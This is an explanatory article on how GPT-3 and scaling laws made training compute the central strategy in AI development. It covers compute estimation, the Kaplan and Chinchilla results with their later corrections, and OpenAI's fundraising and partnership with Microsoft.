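# GPT-3 and the rise of training compute as the main strategy in AI development

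## Training compute and language models before 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. OpenAI, an AI company, trained it in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as close to GPT-2's, with a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the training text and the length of training.

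Microsoft had built OpenAI a cluster of about ten thousand chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest earlier language models had used about a thousand chips or fewer. GPT-3 worked well enough that AI companies spent the next six years competing to raise their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

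### What a training run does

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation made up mostly of multiplication and addition. Its parameters are the numbers used as multipliers. Before training, these are random, so the output is gibberish.

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens). The text already contains the real next token, so the computer can score the prediction immediately. The score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, averaged over many positions, and a lower loss means better predictions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and equal probabilities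 for all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary give about 10.8.

The computer then works out the gradient for each parameter, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a new batch of text. In the standard runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), each batch held 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and the cycle ran 250,000 times. The text doesn't need labels, so almost any text can be used for training. Practitioners call this stage pretraining because a second stage usually follows it.

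The multiplications in a neural network come in large blocks whose parts do not depend on each other, so a GPU can do thousands of them at the same time. Researchers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a training run in total floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the totals are unwieldy, researchers often use petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Real runs fall short of the chips' rated speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The fraction of the rated speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

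### How to count training compute

Kaplan and colleagues give a rule for estimating the training compute of Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. As a token passes forward through the network, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2*N* for the whole network.

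The way back, which produces the gradients, costs about twice as much. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), a study of how to train Transformers faster, divides it into two jobs. One finds how the loss depends on each layer's input, which the computer needs in order to continue to the layer before. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters, which it needs in order to adjust them. Each job is a multiplication of about the same size as the forward one, so each costs roughly 2*N*, and the backward pass costs 4*N*. Over all the tokens:

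training compute ≈ (2 + 4) × *N* × *D* = 6*ND*

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, or ten years of continuous computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such estimates, gives the same figure, rounded to 3 × 10²³, in its May 2024 analysis *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

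The rule is approximate. It leaves out the computation for comparing each token with the others in its passage, which would add about 1.4% for GPT-3 by Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. It also covers only one successful run, not the experiments or failed attempts before it.

When a paper gives too little detail for this kind of count, the estimator has to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the core of a 2018 study of training compute, does this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, each rated at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, for five and a half days. At 33% utilisation, that is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. The two methods often agree about this closely, though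 OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two. At the same rate, the two cards would have needed more than nine thousand years to train GPT-3.

### From the Transformer to GPT-2

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. They read a passage one token at a time, and each step could not begin until the previous one had finished, so training made poor use of chips that can perform thousands of operations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team mostly from Google, introduced the Transformer. It relies on attention, a mechanism by which each position in a passage draws directly on other positions, so training can process all the tokens in a passage simultaneously.

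"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a model for translation. The larger version was trained in three and a half days on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. OpenAI later estimated its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days and listed it among notable results that used modest compute. Training GPT-3 took roughly 40,000 times as much.

OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues. They trained a Transformer of about 117 million parameters to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. One such task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. This approach beat the previous best results on 9 of 12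 tasks, often against systems designed for the specific task. It could still do worse than earlier systems where labelled examples were scarce, scoring 56% on a dataset of about 2,500 examples, against 61.7% for a recurrent network.

Google's BERT came out that October. For comparison with GPT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built one version to the same size, which they put at 110 million parameters. GPT predicts each token from the tokens before it, whereas BERT learns to fill in a randomly hidden 15% of tokens from the context on both sides. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, GPT averaged 75.1, the BERT of equal size 79.6, and a larger BERT with 340 million parameters 82.1. The change of method, together with about four times as much training text, gained 4.5 points without adding parameters, and tripling the parameters gained another 2.5. These results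 alone did not make size the obvious thing to pursue.

Both projects left users with the same routine of pretraining one network and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each task. Fine-tuning took little compute, and Devlin and colleagues estimated that anyone with the pretrained network could reproduce any result in their paper in an hour or less on a single Google Cloud TPU. The bottleneck was labelled data, because each task usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental patterns in them, so that its test scores overstate what it can do. They added that people usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples to learn a new task.

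In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, its first serious attempt to skip the second stage, task-specific training. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described it as "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it without task-specific training in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. To get a summary, for example, they gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:" and let it continue.

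GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets used to test text prediction. It scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 89 for people. That score matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. The team wrote that the model's performance without task-specific training was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

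### How fast training compute was growing

The largest training runs of those years were for games. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the study with the AlexNet estimate in it, followed the biggest runs from 2012 onwards and found that their compute had doubled every 3.4 months. That made a 300,000-fold rise by the time of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that Google's lab DeepMind published in 2017. Moore's Law, with its doubling every two years, would have given a factor of seven. (Some sources say 3.5 months. That was OpenAI's original figure, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves in a quotation.)

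Faster chips explain part of the rise in training compute. OpenAI credited most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, when the faster growth began.

The study measured the compute used to train individual models, which OpenAI thought was more likely than the size of any data centre to track the capabilities of the best models. It included only well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail for an estimate, and it aimed to estimate the compute for each to within a factor of two or three. These results are a thin basis for a growth rate, because a few systems chosen partly for their heavy use of compute, with the largest at the end, will produce a steep line.

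OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months soon stopped fitting new systems. In a 2021 analysis, the researcher Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, when the trend predicted about 500 times as much. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues cite his analysis in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They gathered 123 systems, compared with the 15 they count behind OpenAI's figure, and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022. They also proposed that very large corporate runs had formed a separate category since late 2015, doubling about every ten months, though they were not confident about where to draw the boundary. When they restricted their data to the years OpenAI covered, they got 3.7 months, so OpenAI's calculation was sound and the error came from extending the trend beyond those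 years.

Epoch AI found that much of the distortion in the trend comes from two systems, AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which steepen it before 2018 and flatten it afterwards. Most of their compute went into playing simulated games to produce training data. Excluding them, Epoch AI estimated that compute among the ten largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, doubling roughly every six months. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, which is slower than OpenAI's original tenfold figure but still far faster than Moore's Law.

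Language models started well below this frontier. Epoch AI estimates that they caught up with it around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. A company that wanted to train a much larger language model in 2019 would therefore have needed roughly as much computation as DeepMind had already used on Go.

### Whether larger models would keep improving

The benefits of that spending were much less clear. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-2 announcement that it expected performance to rise further with more compute and data. Radford and colleagues had provided some evidence for this by training the model in four sizes.

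| Parameters | Last word of a passage: accuracy | Last word of a passage: perplexity | Missing noun in a children's book: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | 35.13 | 87.65% |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 15.60 | 92.35% |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 10.87 | 93.45% |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 8.63 | 93.30% |

Perplexity is another form of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It still fell by a fifth at the last step. All four models also underfit their training text, meaning they had not yet learned everything they could from it.

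A sceptic could also cite the same table. In the first column of results, each doubling of parameters adds about six points at the start but only about three at the end. On the missing nouns, the largest model did slightly worse than the one half its size. Some flattening is natural as a score nears its ceiling, which might explain the noun result, but the largest model's 63% in the first column is far below the human score of over 95%.

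Radford and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-2's extra size and data could make up for reading text in only one direction, a weakness that BERT had revealed. OpenAI had also conceded in its compute study that massive compute sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

The direct way to test whether larger models would keep improving was to pay for a training run far larger than GPT-2's. A cheaper way was to train many small models, fit a formula for how the loss falls as models grow, and extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues published such formulas, known as scaling laws, in January 2020.

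## How scaling laws predicted the return on a larger training run

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of the same datasets, using about 50 years of GPU time. They reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error followed a power law in all four fields, meaning that each time the data grew by a given factor, the error shrank by a fixed factor. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. For language modelling the curve was shallow, with exponents of 0.06 to 0.09, where most earlier theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) then examined model size and data together.

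Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, rather than recurrent language models like Baidu's, and they added compute to the list of things to vary. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They trained on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text, with about 23 billion tokens, and on subsets as small as 22 million. Changing the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

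### The three laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one formula for each thing that could hold a model back.

| What limits the model | Formula for the loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | loss × 0.95 |
| Training tokens, *D* | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | loss × 0.94 |
| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | loss × 0.97 |

Each formula applies only when the other resources are plentiful. Increasing only the model size or only the amount of training text eventually stops helping because the other becomes the limit. The compute formula also assumes that the model is the best size for the compute budget and that the training batches are small enough to use compute efficiently.

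The exponent determines how much the loss falls as compute increases. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.79. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times the compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation at the upper end. This consistency made the trend useful for deciding whether to pay for a run far larger than any in the study.

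For GPT-3's 3,650 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives

(3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,650)^0.050 ≈ 1.76.

The loss is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm, and corresponds to a perplexity of about six. A run with a hundredth of the compute should reach a loss of about 2.22 nats.

The real forecast was the slope of the line, and the figure of 1.76 is less reliable than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues say the constants in the formulas have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and on the dataset, and GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text. A second fit in the same paper, for runs at a fixed batch size, has an exponent of 0.057 and would put GPT-3 at 1.61, though Kaplan and colleagues recommended the first fit for predictions.

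Brown and colleagues plotted loss against training compute for GPT-3, seven smaller versions of it and six tiny models with as few as 100,000 parameters. The earlier power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure".

### Why OpenAI made the model so large

A developer can use extra compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute^0.73, while the number of training tokens grows only as compute^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

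Kaplan and colleagues suggested that big models "may be more important than big data" because large models learn more from each token. A large model uses more compute per token, but it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and in their data the second effect was larger. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute was therefore to train a large model and stop early, while its loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. Researchers more typically trained until little improvement remained. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, compared with this practice, stopping early required a model 2.7 times larger but used 65% less compute.

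Brown and colleagues cite this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on "many fewer tokens than is typical". A smaller GPT-3 model with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter descendant of BERT. GPT-3 itself was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Even so, OpenAI followed the formula only in part, making GPT-3 smaller than the calculated optimum and training it on more data. With its published constants, the formula gives between 310 and 520 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget, depending on how one corrects for batch size, and fewer than 200 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

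Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grows only as compute^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about compute^−0.03 under the data law, but it falls as compute^−0.05 under the compute law. At a large enough scale, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They guessed that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text.

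The paper describes this point as "many orders of magnitude away", but GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it in compute a few months later. The contradiction came from the paper's estimate of how slowly data should grow, which turned out to be wrong.

### DeepMind's correction

Large models over the next two years mostly followed GPT-3's approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether this was the best use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, which is the one that gives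 the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget.

First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute. This gave a best model size growing as compute^0.50. Next they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. Small models ran out of capacity and large ones ran out of training, so the loss traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley moved as compute^0.49. The third method fitted a formula to all the final losses:

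loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by limited parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Since compute *C* is 6*ND*, one can replace *D* with *C*/(6*N*) and find the *N* that minimizes the total. This optimal *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted value of β/(α+β) was 0.46.

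By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion. The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on less than a tenth of the tokens recommended for its size.

Applied to GPT-3's budget, the rule sets *D* = 20*N*, so that compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*². Then

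*N* = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰,

or 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at full scale by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Because it was smaller, Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

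Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison had only two large runs, with none at intermediate scales. Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates) and a modified tokenizer. Its training text, four times as long, was more likely to contain test material, so they put less weight on the text-prediction results than on MMLU and BIG-bench. These are fair concerns, but Chinchilla's lead was large and appeared on nearly all the tests.

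### Why the two studies disagreed

Both teams had trained hundreds of Transformers on web text, but they got different exponents, 0.73 in one study and 0.50 in the other. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and normally falls over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

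The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 experiment and corrected it one step at a time, over more than 900 runs. They started from Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent of 0.88, before the batch-size correction that lowered it to 0.73.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
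|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 paper | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the network's last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size and optimiser to each model, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest single change came from counting the last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer turns the network's result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about a tenth of the computation in a large model but about nine tenths in the smallest ones. Leaving it out made small models look far smaller than they were and seem to need far less compute, so the best model size seemed to grow steeply with compute.

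The warm-up, an initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, distorted the results in the same direction. It was the same length for every model, so the small ones had to train longer than was efficient to get past it. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, changed the exponent by only about 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer by starting from DeepMind's fitted formula. They used it to simulate training curves for models in the size range studied in 2020, and counted parameters without embeddings. The exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five very small models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

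So the 2020 advice rested on errors that were noticeable only in small models. Researchers could only afford to experiment on small models, and a slight error in the slope of the line fitted to those results became a large error when the line was extended to the size of GPT-3.

### Checking the check

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that Chinchilla's analysis was also flawed when they tried to reproduce its third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 runs from a chart in the published PDF, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula did not fit these points. For a model on Chinchilla's scale, it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that DeepMind had used. The reported uncertainty was also far too small, and would have required some 600,000 training runs to justify.

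DeepMind's team confirmed the cause. Their fitting software had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and it stopped before finding the best answer. Rounding in the printed constants made the fit look worse still. The corrected formula is

loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366,

and it brings the third method back to about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more exact reading of the chart. It gives an exponent of about 0.50, with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than the published one.

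The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of how much GPT-3's imbalance between parameters and training tokens hurt its performance. It predicts a loss of 2.009 for a model with GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and 1.992 for the 51-billion-parameter alternative. (These figures can't be compared with the 1.76 calculated earlier, which is for a different dataset and tokenizer.) The gap is under 1%, but even small improvements at this level take a lot of compute. A run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute. The corrected formula therefore still largely supports OpenAI's decision to scale up, though not the balance it chose.

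The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter seems to hold reasonably well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it close to optimal on the Pile, a public text collection that DeepMind had not trained on. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for lowering training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run for each answer. Meta's Llama 3, at 70 billion parameters, was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

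Researchers in 2026 are still adjusting the formulas, with mixed results:

- *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the way the 2020 formula links model size and data. On one dataset, with a restricted set of runs to fit, this cut the error on the most distant predictions to about a sixth of Chinchilla's. With the full set of runs the two were almost level.
- *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested fits to runs that all shared one ratio of tokens to parameters. They did poorly at predicting other ratios, and the 2020 formula did worse than Chinchilla's.
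- In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports predictions within 1% for five models trained with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that the promise of predictable performance at large scale "proved difficult to keep", and cites the disagreement between the two founding studies. There is also no settled explanation of why scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still warns that a scaling law can summarise results without giving a complete causal mechanism. In practice, a forecast is safest for training runs similar to those used to fit the law.

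### From loss to abilities

People buy a model for what it can do rather than for its loss. The loss is an average over every token, including commas and the predictable second halves of common phrases, and it does not show which tokens improved. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. They thought steady progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model could do.

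The connection between a model's loss and its benchmark scores can be loose. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97, a difference of just over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. DeepMind could not have predicted the size of that gain from the formula.

Loss is still a good guide to ranking similar models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), benchmark results for models trained in different ways fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. But researchers have to measure that curve before they can use it to predict results, and the models in that study had at most 600 million parameters. Porian and colleagues note that most abilities of interest do not appear in models that small, and call predicting those abilities from small experiments an important open problem.

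In 2020, OpenAI had a formula to predict GPT-3's loss, but it had none to predict whether the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that this ability would grow with scale as the loss fell, and they trained GPT-3 to test this.

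## How OpenAI raised the money and chose to build GPT-3

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with far too little money to build a model of GPT-3's size. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

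OpenAI's researchers at first saw a lack of ideas as a bigger obstacle than a lack of chips. Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and later the lab's chief scientist, told Musk in February 2016 that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". Sixteen months later he told Musk that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

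### Dota 2 and the need for compute

By then OpenAI was building a program that learned Dota 2, a five-against-five video game, by playing against itself. The researchers began with a simpler one-against-one version of the game. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman testified that the first bot trained on 16 ordinary processor cores. He said the team doubled the cores every week, and the bot became twice as good each time. According to live coverage of the trial, they kept "thinking this would peter out, but it never did" (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026).

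"Twice as good" is imprecise, and Brockman was a defendant recalling events from nine years earlier. But Sutskever had told Musk much the same thing in June 2017, reporting that a single Dota experiment now used thousands of cores and that adding more still improved the results.

Sutskever also explained why this changed the competition with Google. Previously, a large cluster only let a lab run many experiments at once, and this advantage was small enough that a university could keep up. Now hundreds of chips could work together on one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. He thought the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10- to 100-fold, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

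In July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he estimated would cost at most $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million to run for a year. OpenAI could just about afford that. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, according to the opening statement of OpenAI's lawyer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially in later years. He thought AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a very broad range of work) would ultimately take "less than $10B in hardware". Even a fraction of that sum was far more than the donors had given. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, already had about 100,000 GPUs.

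Sutskever thought AI needed new ideas as well as more compute. His email listed several that were missing, and he expected researchers to find them once they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He compared compute to a particle accelerator, because physicists whose machine is too small cannot learn how the universe works, however clever they are. Some of his other forecasts were badly wrong, including that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. Language models were hardly part of the plan, and he favoured self-play in simulated worlds.

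OpenAI (2024) selected these emails and published them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it. The selection matters more for the quarrel over control than for the need for money, on which the two sides largely agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk himself testified about the founders' search for enough funding to compete with Google and their plan for a for-profit subsidiary.

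### The search for investors

OpenAI's bot beat the world's best one-on-one Dota players on August 11, 2017. That night, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

Musk wanted to hold most of the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. Brockman and Sutskever told him on September 20 that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime.

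Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI still needed the money. Brockman had told Musk in January that potential backers had an "appetite" for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty was to humanity. It was hard to attract large investments and remain a nonprofit. By December 2018, Altman estimated that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and was arranging to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk answered that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

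### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI (2019) wrote in the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, so it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

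OpenAI capped the returns that investors and employees could earn, negotiating the limit with each of them in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so this cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on roughly the scale it hoped for. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

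The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came before their financial interests. According to an October 2022 text message that OpenAI published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

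These protections were substantial on paper, but they depended on the directors, and OpenAI said openly that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes". Three of the eight directors were employees. Hoffman was one of the five outsiders, and his charitable foundation was among the investors.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

Four months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI* that the two companies would jointly develop supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling products based on OpenAI's research.

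Exclusivity meant that OpenAI would run its projects on Azure and not on a rival service such as Google's. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) reported for Fortune that Altman said the investment was "cash" and not a billion dollars of Azure credits. Unlike credits, cash could also be used to pay salaries. But OpenAI planned to spend heavily on cloud computing and had agreed to use only Microsoft's, so much of the money would presumably return to Microsoft. The deal gave Microsoft a large customer as well as a stake, and gave OpenAI a partner with reason to build machines for very large training runs, including the cluster of about ten thousand chips.

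Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology in its own products where OpenAI chose to license it. OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead.

GPT-2 may have helped to close the deal. According to a reader's notes (Wink, 2025) on *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, a demonstration of the model was enough for Bill Gates to approve the investment.

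Altman expected OpenAI to need more than a billion dollars. That October, he said it would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". By 2023, Microsoft had invested a total of $13 billion.

### Whether the deal betrayed OpenAI's purpose

Some of OpenAI's critics in 2019 had complaints that weren't about its structure. Vanian's article mentions people who thought OpenAI exaggerated its technology, and quotes Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, who called it "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project". The best record of the charge of betrayal is Musk's lawsuit, which he filed in 2024, after starting a rival company, xAI.

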